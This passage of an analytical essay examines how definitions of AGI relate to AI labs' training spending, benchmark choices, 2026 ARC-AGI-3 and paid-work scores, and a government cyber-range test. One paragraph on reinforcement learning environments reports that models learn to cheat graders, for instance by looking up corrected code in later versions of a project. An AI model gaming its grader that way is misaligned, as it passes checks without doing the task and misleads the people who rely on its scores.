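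Similarly, *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) classifies only 34 of 150 AI topics as declining, compared with 45 rising and 71 roughly stable. None of these studies can show how far researchers were drawn by money and how far by a method that gets better results.

### What researchers say they value

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied how researchers justify their work. They chose 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read more than 3,500 sentences and noted every property that those researchers presented as desirable.

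Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. But 68% mentioned no societal need, and only 15% explained how the work was connected to one. The researchers mostly appealed to the concerns of other researchers, such as better results on shared tests. If they had set out to automate paid work, they would presumably have said which work they had in mind.

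The high figure for generalisation is less reassuring than it seems, because machine learning researchers often use the word to mean doing well on new examples from the same source as the training data. That is much easier than learning an unfamiliar task.

In this research, the share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% in the earlier period to 55% in the later one. Since then, conference papers have become a worse guide to what companies are doing. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that the industry-funded share at ten top conferences rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) also reports that the share of papers with industry authors has declined notably since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Companies may be publishing on their own websites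 instead, or keeping more of their work secret.

### How a job becomes a reward

Spending shows more directly what labs want. A growing share goes to reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces or problem sets with automatic grading. In these environments, a model attempts a task many times, and the training program makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at labs and at the startups that supply them.

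Suppose a lab wants to teach a model part of a sales analyst's job. A supplier builds a copy of a spreadsheet program and writes a task, such as making a table of revenue by region from raw sales data. It also provides a grader, which might compare the model's table with a correct one. The model tries the task 64 times, earning a reward of 1 for a correct table and 0 for a wrong one. In a simple version of a common method, the program then compares each attempt with the average:

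adjustment = reward − average reward.

If 16 of 64 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Each success then gets +0.75, which makes the model more likely to do the same, and each failure gets −0.25. If all 64 fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing. For this reason, several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks on which a model already succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time. A lab might drop a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

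Anything the grader doesn't check has no effect on training. The model in this example learns to make the table, but not to ask whether the sales director needed a different one. It may also learn to cheat, for instance by looking up the corrected code in later versions of the same project when the task is to fix a bug. Suppliers and researchers named such cheating a top concern, and preventing it takes many rounds of revision.

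When work has no correct answer to compare with, labs need criteria for judging it, and they have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write them, according to 新智元. One of these professionals, a content marketer called Katya, lost her work to AI and then took a job through Mercor writing example requests, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. Each task took hours. The project stopped two days after she joined, and nobody told her whose model it was for.

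### What the training costs

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Suppliers have grown quickly. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Fleet, a two-year-old startup that sells environments, is valued at $750 million, according to Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*.

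Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain. The price of a website copy is from SemiAnalysis, which also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. The lawyers' rate is from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
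| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 |
| One hour of a lawyer's time | $400 |

These prices matter for Nilsson's hope that jobs would favour general methods because there are too many jobs to program one at a time. If a lab bought 1,000 tasks for an occupation at $2,000 each and spent $2,400 on computing for each task, the total would be $4.4 million. Doing the same for all 923 occupations on Mercor's map would cost about $4.1 billion, less than a quarter of the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research in 2026.

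Nobody knows whether 1,000 tasks would be enough, and no supplier can sell a reliable grader for decisions whose results take years to appear. Much of the work the map covers is also physical. But if the estimate is even roughly right, cost alone no longer forces labs to build a system that can learn jobs by itself.

Spending went first to math and coding, and tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records are now a major area of growth. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This doesn't show that a definition of AGI caused the spending, because a company that sells software to offices has good reason to concentrate on such tasks however its charter defines AGI.

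### What companies advertise

If definitions of AGI had a strong influence, companies with different definitions should promote different tests. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released flagship models within a month of each other in late 2025, which allows a fairly clean comparison. OpenAI defined AGI economically, while researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed cognitive definitions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which he describes mainly by its intellectual abilities.

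The table shows four tests that all three companies reported, with GDPval for comparison:

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in real software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| τ2-bench | Handles customer service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers advanced science questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solves unfamiliar puzzles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
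| GDPval | Does office tasks from 44 occupations | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI promoted its model with a puzzle test that Chollet designed around a cognitive definition. Google reported results on Vending-Bench 2, where a model's score is the money it makes running a simulated vending machine business. GDPval fits the idea that definitions matter, but OpenAI also built that test and had an obvious interest in promoting it.

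Even this difference did not last. OpenAI left GDPval off its launch page for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, while Anthropic's official results for Claude Fable 5.2 in November included the Remote Labor Index. Commercial pressure explains this pattern better than the companies' definitions of AGI do, because all three companies sell to programmers and large firms and want their models to look intelligent as well as useful.

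The similarity in the tests companies report may exaggerate how much their priorities agree, since companies choose tests partly because their rivals have already reported them. A launch page also shows what a company wants customers to notice, which may differ from what it trains on. The idea that AGI means doing people's jobs could also influence Google and Anthropic without appearing in any official definition.

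### The objection to replacing people

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects to the aim of building machines that match people, which economic and cognitive definitions of AGI often share. In "The Turing Trap" (2022), he argues that machines that imitate workers weaken those workers' bargaining power, while machines that help people do new things keep human labour valuable. He argues that if the ancient Greeks had automated all their existing work, such as weaving tunics and repairing carts, they would have had plenty of tunics and leisure but no antibiotics or aeroplanes.

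In "The Wrong Kind of AI?" (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo worry about automation that is only just good enough to replace someone. If a worker costs $30 an hour and a machine does the same job for $29, the employer will switch. The economy gains $1 an hour, but the worker loses $30 an hour until he finds other work. They would prefer more AI that creates tasks for people, for example by showing a teacher what each pupil has misunderstood so that she can teach them individually.

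AI labs' work on mathematics is hard to explain as an attempt to save wages. Only a few thousand people in the United States are employed as mathematicians, so replacing them all would save at most a few hundred million dollars a year. OpenAI still trained o1, the model that began the current wave of reinforcement learning, on math and coding problems, and AI systems proved several long-open theorems in 2026. A new proof is also something people didn't have before, which makes it more like a new product than a cheaper version of an existing one.

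Automating AI research fits the objection better, because labs are trying to replace some of their own staff. But those staff are a tiny part of the workforce, and labs mainly want faster progress. Labs therefore choose some work because it is easy to check or might improve everything else, not only to maximise the share of today's paid work that their models can do.

### One goal or several

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of AGI includes a judgement about what is worth building. A definition that leaves out physical tasks, for instance, makes developers more likely to neglect machines that can do them. This argument about incentives is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

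In the 2025 paper "Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research", Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to making AGI, however defined, the goal of the whole field. They argue that a shared label can make researchers think they agree when they don't, and that luck and funding can make a goal dominant even if it isn't a good one. They also argue that talking about generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for. They recommend that the field pursue a larger number of more specific goals.

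The same labs already pursue office work, mathematics and AI research, so talk of AGI has not confined them to one kind of task. Their use of similar methods for all three may be a bigger problem. If large language models have a serious limitation, a lab could have no alternative ready, however many goals it has. This worry motivated Klinger and colleagues' study, and adding more tasks would not address it.

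### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think it is a mistake to aim for generality at all. People seem general to themselves because they rarely notice what they can't do. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for systems that can learn to outperform people at any important human task, and can also do useful things that people cannot.

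One paper criticises OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. The paper argues that how quickly a system learns a new task is easier to measure. Despite the word "specialization" in its title, its position is close to Chollet's.

Part of their case for specialisation rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method does best on every possible problem. The theorem is correct but proves little about jobs, because it averages over all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, while real jobs share skills such as reading, arithmetic and planning. Their better argument is that a system with limited resources should do one task better if it doesn't have to use any of them on others. This argument is weaker the more the tasks help each other.

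Rapid progress in mathematics gives them some support, because labs achieved it by giving models a lot of practice in one area. But o1 was a general-purpose model, and OpenAI trained it on mathematics partly in the hope of improving its reasoning elsewhere, so it was probably not trying to build a specialist.

### The Goodhart singularity

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI that can do AI research would mainly become better at whatever the lab can measure. Many people instead expect such AI to improve itself rapidly and soon become better than people at everything.

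Reed's argument starts from how labs improve models now. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects a single observed failure. Reed takes this as a sign that models become good at what they practise but improve little elsewhere. He adds that the necessary practice material doesn't exist for most jobs. The internet contains a great deal of the software that programmers produce, but for running a company it has mostly descriptions of how to do it. He compares training on those descriptions to teaching a machine chess with commentary instead of games.

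Reed argues that simulation would not solve the problem because a lab cannot check a simulated job without access to the real one. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's automatic grading. He concludes that a lab has to put its models to work in the economy and learn from the results.

This makes Reed an unusual ally of the economic definition. He distrusts benchmarks of paid work as much as any other benchmark, but he trusts "the voter, the customer, the economy, and the bottom line", and three of those four measures are economic.

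The labs' success in mathematics is consistent with his argument, which predicts fast progress in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof inside the data centre. Evidence against it would have to show that training on mathematics or AI research also makes models much better at work that is hard to check. When he wrote the essay in May 2026, he had seen no convincing evidence that reinforcement learning transfers this well. One founder told Barber and Denain that math tasks transfer less well than others, though a founder who sells other environments has a reason to say so.

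The weakest step in Reed's argument is his reply to the possibility that automated researchers might invent a system that learns any new job within moments of starting it. He says they could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without varied, real problems. But a lab could generate thousands of unfamiliar games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and keep whichever method learned new ones fastest, with no customers involved. Reed could answer that such games have fixed rules and clear goals, a caveat ARC Prize itself makes. His conclusion then depends on how far an ability to learn games carries over to learning jobs.

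## 2026: scores on paid work compared with scores on unfamiliar tasks

The imagined office machine would score high on paid work and low on anything unlike its training. If labs' investment in office tasks is crowding out general competence, real models' scores should be rising on paid work and staying flat on unfamiliar tasks. Results from 2026 offer a way to check this, because ARC Prize released a new test of unfamiliar tasks that year while labs were spending heavily on simulated workplaces.

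### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what these actions do or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize set up its own studio to make 135 of these games, which contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers tried to make every game different. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

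ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and mostly work in different ways, so practising on the public ones should not help much.

Each game has several levels, and the score for a level depends on how many moves the player needs:

level score = (baseline moves ÷ moves used)²

The baseline is the number of moves taken by a fairly good human player, roughly the middle one among those who finished the level. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 moves scores 25%. A model can earn a little extra by beating the baseline, up to a cap. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

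ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept the games that at least two of them finished. Its report that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

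When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Sol's score was close to the 6.7% that a player would get by learning the controls but finishing only the first level of each five-level game, at the baseline pace.

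### How much depends on the harness

Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved hard mathematical problems and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's researchers found that ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of this record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

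OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old material that the standard harness would have deleted. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses these settings in its own products and trains its models to work with them.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between companies fair. An earlier experiment showed good reason to be wary of harnesses. Researchers built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited only some of the games. OpenAI's settings contained no strategy for any game, so this objection applies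 much less to them.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and ARC Prize tested it with and without its reasoning preserved between moves. The harness that preserves the reasoning is called the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
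| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

Higher reasoning effort made the runs cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than its best score with the standard harness.

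The standard harness puts every model in the same position, which makes it better for comparing two companies' models. Its scores partly reflect how well a model chooses what to write down, because the model loses its reasoning after every move and must rely on its notes. The Provider Adapter tests the system that a customer can use, so the 99.9% is better evidence of whether existing machines can learn unfamiliar games.

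Many reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With reasoning preserved, it rose from about 30% for Sol, by OpenAI's estimate, to 99.9% for Astra. Either increase is very large for two models released two months apart.

Different performances can produce a score near 62.7%. A model would get about that much by finishing every level with 26% more moves than the baseline, or slightly more by finishing four levels out of five in the baseline number of moves and failing the last.

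Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also changed its own ARC-AGI-3 score, from 98.6% in a draft of the launch page to 99.99% in the published version. These figures roughly match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better run. OpenAI told Fortune that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. ARC Prize published both harness results on launch day and now does so for other models too, although it had originally planned an official ranking without special harnesses.

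### Did Astra learn to learn?

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. His foundation called GPT-6 Astra a step change. However, TNW reports that the foundation's co-founder, Mike Knoop, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

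ARC Prize was especially impressed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for recording the state of the board and planning moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this vindicating because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He said the key question was how robust the ability is. He suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and would do best where a computer can check the answer.

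Marcus wrote this on the day of the release and labelled it very tentative. His question still matters for the economic definition, because a new employee also has to work out how an unfamiliar workplace operates. However, workplaces seldom have fixed rules or a clear signal that a task is finished.

A less flattering explanation is that Astra was already familiar with games of this kind. OpenAI had been studying ARC-AGI-3 closely since at least July, and a lab could train on thousands of invented games in the same style without seeing any of the hidden ones. Something like this may have happened with the earlier ARC puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to colour number 3 as green and number 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use that colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The model had presumably seen many such puzzles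 in training.

There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on imitation games. If it did, the result would still have some value, because the hidden games require a player to discover new rules. But Astra's score would be more like that of a person who has played puzzle games for years than that of someone who has never seen one, and Chollet's definition of intelligence discounts that kind of experience.

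Other companies caught up quickly. By November 20, ARC Prize's results page listed scores of 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These scores could reflect either training on imitations of the test or general progress. If all three companies trained on imitations, the test lost much of its value within eight months, whereas general progress would make the fear that labs are building systems that are good only at office work look exaggerated.

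The results page also shows how easily two tests of the same supposed ability can come apart:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

These models scored about the same on the grid puzzles but differently on the games. Some of that difference may come from the harness, since the page combines results from different ones. Even so, a high score on one version of a cognitive test poorly predicted the score on the next version, and critics make the same complaint about paid-work scores.

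### The same two models on paid work

So far, scores on unfamiliar tasks have not stalled, contrary to the prediction. The same prediction was that scores on paid work would rise, but they did not rise between Sol and Astra.

Artificial Analysis combines its tests in an Intelligence Index that includes a good deal of office work. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra and Sol both scored 61 on the index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. At maximum effort, Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol because its price per word was two and a half times as high.

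The equal totals conceal changes in both directions:

| Test | What it covers | Change from Sol to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Unfamiliar games | Up from 7.8% to 62.7% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office tasks from 44 occupations | Down about 80 rating points |
| AA-Briefcase | Projects lasting several weeks | Up about 80 rating points |
| τ³-Banking | Customer support | Down 2 to 3 points |
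| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary software | Up from 65.7% to 72.6% |
| Coding Agent Index | Programming | Up 2 points |

On the usual scale for such ratings, a drop of 80 points means that a judge who was equally likely to choose either of two models would now choose the weaker one about 39% of the time. This is a noticeable decline on the test derived from OpenAI's own measure of valuable work. On OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, OpenAI reports that Astra was also faster, taking roughly 40 minutes per task compared with 75 for Sol.

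Scores on the two broadest tests of office work moved in opposite directions, possibly because the tests are designed differently. GDPval gives a model exactly the files a task requires, while AA-Briefcase gives it thousands of files and many linked tasks, so it has to understand the situation before it can do useful work. This is closer to playing an unfamiliar game than making a spreadsheet from complete instructions is. Astra improved at the analysis in AA-Briefcase but got worse at presentation, where Sol still led all models. Weaker presentation may also explain part of Astra's decline on GDPval-AA.

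This would mean that an ability to learn carries over to paid work only when the work requires some learning. The explanation is attractive, but it was proposed after the results were known and is based on two models. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of its index the next day, so the score of 61 cannot be used as a baseline for later models.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by paid work, but the most prominent evidence at Astra's launch was a puzzle-game score, which suits the cognitive definition better. As EconoTimes (2026) noted, without a GDPval result it was unclear whether Astra met OpenAI's own standard.

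### Rankings across tests

Comparing more models, however, shows that the best scores on both kinds of test rose sharply in 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of jobs that people were paid for, the best reported automation rate rose almost tenfold between February and November. On ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games that nobody had seen before, the best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% between March and September.

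Three models show the same pattern:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 41.3% |

The newest model scores far higher than the other two on both benchmarks. The other two rank in a different order on each, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the difference in order means very little.

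ARC-AGI-3 is not much use for ranking the newest models, because GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra all score between 97% and 100%. On GDPx, the benchmark of highly paid specialist work, the same four range from 9.6% to 19.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on both tests, but GPT-6 Astra is second on the ARC-AGI-3 games and last of the four on GDPx.

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to place all models on a single scale. As Epoch AI explains, each benchmark gets a curve showing what score to expect from a model at each point on the scale. The curve is S-shaped:

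expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150, but one has a steepness of 0.3 and the other 0.1. A model at 160 should score 95% on the steep one and 73% on the shallow one. The steep benchmark separates models near 150 very well, but models will soon saturate it. Because the curves overlap, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if nobody gave them the same tests.

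Astra scored 169 on this index, ahead of 267 other models, according to Pixel Magazine. Another broad index placed it level with its predecessor. Much of the difference comes from what the indices contain. Astra was strongest in mathematics, knowledge and puzzles, while Fable 5.1 led on most programming tests, and Epoch had only one programming result for Astra at the time.

Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Labs began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning in the same period. If training on checkable tasks had been holding back progress on other tasks, progress on a broad index would probably have slowed.

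However, an index of this kind can fail to show crowding out. If a model gained ten points on office tests and lost ten on tests of learning, its average might not change. Researchers would have to check how far a model's scores depart from the curves, and in particular whether newer models score below them on unfamiliar tasks. Labs also train with many of the index's benchmarks in mind.

### How much does one general factor explain?

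Psychologists use a general factor to summarise people's tendency to do similarly well on different mental tests. AI models show a similar pattern, and the average rank correlation of 0.79 that Zhu found among twelve benchmarks makes it possible to estimate how much a single dimension explains. For k tests with an average correlation of r, the best single combination of the tests accounts for at least

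[1 + (k − 1) × r] ÷ k

of the variation. With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.79, this is 81%. In other words, if someone tells us one number about a model, we can predict most of the differences in its rankings on all twelve benchmarks.

Part of this is due to the passage of time, since release date accounts for about half the variation in Zhu's main factor. If release date affects the scores only through that factor, the average correlation among models released at the same time would be about 0.65, and one dimension would still explain about 68% of the variation.

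These figures support using a paid-work score as a rough guide to general ability, because a model that does well on economic benchmarks will usually do well on the others. They are less helpful for detecting the imagined office machine. One machine with an unusual profile would barely affect a correlation across Zhu's 96 model configurations, and a general factor can only reflect abilities that some benchmark in the sample tests.

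### Why correlation is not transfer

It is tempting to conclude from a strong general factor that training on one kind of task improves the others. That doesn't follow. Suppose three labs train models on office work and on games, with no transfer at all, and each skill equals the amount of practice:

| Lab | Office practice and skill | Game practice and skill |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | 20 | 20 |
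| Large | 30 | 30 |

The correlation between the skills is perfect because richer labs buy more practice of both kinds. Suppose the large lab decides AGI means office work and moves 15 units of practice from games to office work. Its model's score rises to 45 on office work and falls to 15 on games, and the correlation across the three labs drops to about 0.28. An investor who had relied on the old correlation would have expected the change to improve both skills.

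Among real labs, general progress also produces a correlation between scores on paid work and scores on unfamiliar tasks, because it makes newer models better at nearly everything. This correlation doesn't show how an extra thousand hours of practice on invoices would affect a model's ability to learn a game.

A direct test would compare three copies of the same model on games that none of them had seen. Researchers would train one copy extensively on paid work, train another for the same time on something else, in case any extra training helps, and give the third no extra training. Comparing Sol and Astra is not a direct test, because OpenAI changed many things between them. The rise in scores over 2026 has the same problem. It shows that investment in paid work didn't prevent rapid improvement on unfamiliar tasks, but not that the investment caused any of the improvement or that the improvement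 could not have been faster.

These figures are therefore not enough to determine whether transfer is above or below the threshold of about 0.38 in the simple model of a lab dividing its effort. *ARC-AGI-3* gives one argument for a low value. It says that the models of early 2026 could automate a field only where they had enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check answers, and that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a field in the same way. This description of the models was reasonable when they scored below 1% on the games. It is harder to defend for Astra, which had no specific knowledge of the hidden games, unless OpenAI trained it on close imitations.

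### A conjecture solved by a model that was bad at games

Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem in graph theory, before it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The conjecture is that in any road network where closing a single road never cuts off part of the network, there is a set of round trips that together use every road exactly twice. Mathematicians had tried to prove this for decades.

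It would be very surprising if a graph theorist could settle this problem but could not get past the second level of a simple puzzle game. Sol showed this combination partly because of the harness, which is why OpenAI mentions the conjecture. But even with its reasoning preserved, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, below the estimated human average. A cognitive test therefore greatly underrated what the model could do in mathematics.

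A paid-work score would have missed it too, because a test weighted by wages would include almost no pure mathematics, which employs very few people. Astra went further, and OpenAI announced two results about the gaps between prime numbers along with the model. Astra was also the only model to solve any of the 68 open problems in a new benchmark based on the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. It solved two, with computer-checked proofs. Pixel Magazine reports that attempts cost up to $300 each, and that further runs outside the official score cost more than $220,000.

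These successes in mathematics are difficult to fit into the dispute about definitions. Hardly any person could match them, which counts against describing the models as mere office machines. But a computer can check answers in mathematics, so Marcus would have expected these successes, and they are weak evidence of how a model would handle a dispute between two nurses.

### When a paid-work score misses a danger

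A misleading score could do more harm for hacking than for any other ability. OpenAI found that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of its trials in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into and control. Both models succeeded without help in every completed run, although the institute had hardened the network and not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

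The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target. But the institute had first seen a model beat its small, weakly defended network only in April.

Sol and Astra had the same score on the Intelligence Index, and Astra did worse on GDPval-AA. The newer model always took over the network and the older one never did, but someone who followed only those scores would have concluded that little had changed. A government that waited to take precautions until a model could do most economically valuable work could miss a change like this.

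Testing networks for weaknesses is a paid job, so a benchmark of paid work could include it, as GDPx does. But it would count for very little in an average weighted by wages. The cost of a mistake matters more than the wage, because a break-in at a hospital or power company can cost far more than the hacker would earn from honest work in the same time. This is a good reason not to base safety decisions on any single score, economic or cognitive, but it doesn't require a different definition of AGI.

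### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence* that economic transformation depends on how well AI agents coordinate, as well as on their individual skills. This is a reason to doubt that economic effects reveal how capable machines are. It applies to Nadella's proposal of 10% growth as the real test, which one might prefer if benchmarks of paid work can mislead. Shane Legg, one of the people who introduced the term AGI, wrote the essay at Google DeepMind with two economists.

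AI agents have improved exponentially, but the wider economy looks almost unchanged. Imas explains this puzzle in a summary by calling the single agent "the wrong economic object". Most production takes place in organisations, where many people depend on each other's work, and organisations compete. The economic effect of AI therefore depends on how intelligence functions inside organisations.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a project has ten parts, each done by a different agent, and ten hand-offs at which one agent passes its work to another. The project succeeds only if everything goes right:

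| Chance that each part is right | Chance that each hand-off is right | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% |

Making every agent perfect at its own part hardly helps, but better hand-offs between agents raise the success rate from 32% to 82%. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time would show no progress. Firms might then adopt the system quickly, and an observer judging by economic effects would wrongly conclude that the individual agents had suddenly become much more intelligent.

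Imas and colleagues distinguish economies in which AI is extremely competent, extremely cooperative, or both. They expect the visible transformation to come largely from better coordination, which most benchmarks don't yet track. Better coordination could also allow much larger firms. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm stops growing when organising one more activity internally costs more than buying it from someone else, and agents that coordinate very cheaply could remove that limit. Imas adds that the effects will probably appear in wages before employment or market structure.

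The economy might also lag behind the benchmarks for other reasons. Firms may be slow to reorganise, as they were with earlier technologies, or the benchmarks may exaggerate what the agents can do. In both cases economic data would still be a poor measure of competence, but in the second they would help correct inflated scores.

One could also object that coordination is part of competence. An employee who does excellent work but never tells colleagues about it is not very good at the job, and DeepMind's list of ten faculties includes social cognition. But coordination also depends on things outside any agent, such as whether agents from different companies can exchange files and who has the authority to settle a disagreement. A general intelligence could fail at a project for those reasons, as a talented person can in a badly run office.

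The essay does not reject economic thresholds. Imas and colleagues define levels such as "minimal AGI" by how they transform the economy, which is sensible for economists who want to predict wages. The problem comes when people treat little change in the labour market as evidence that AI is still weak.
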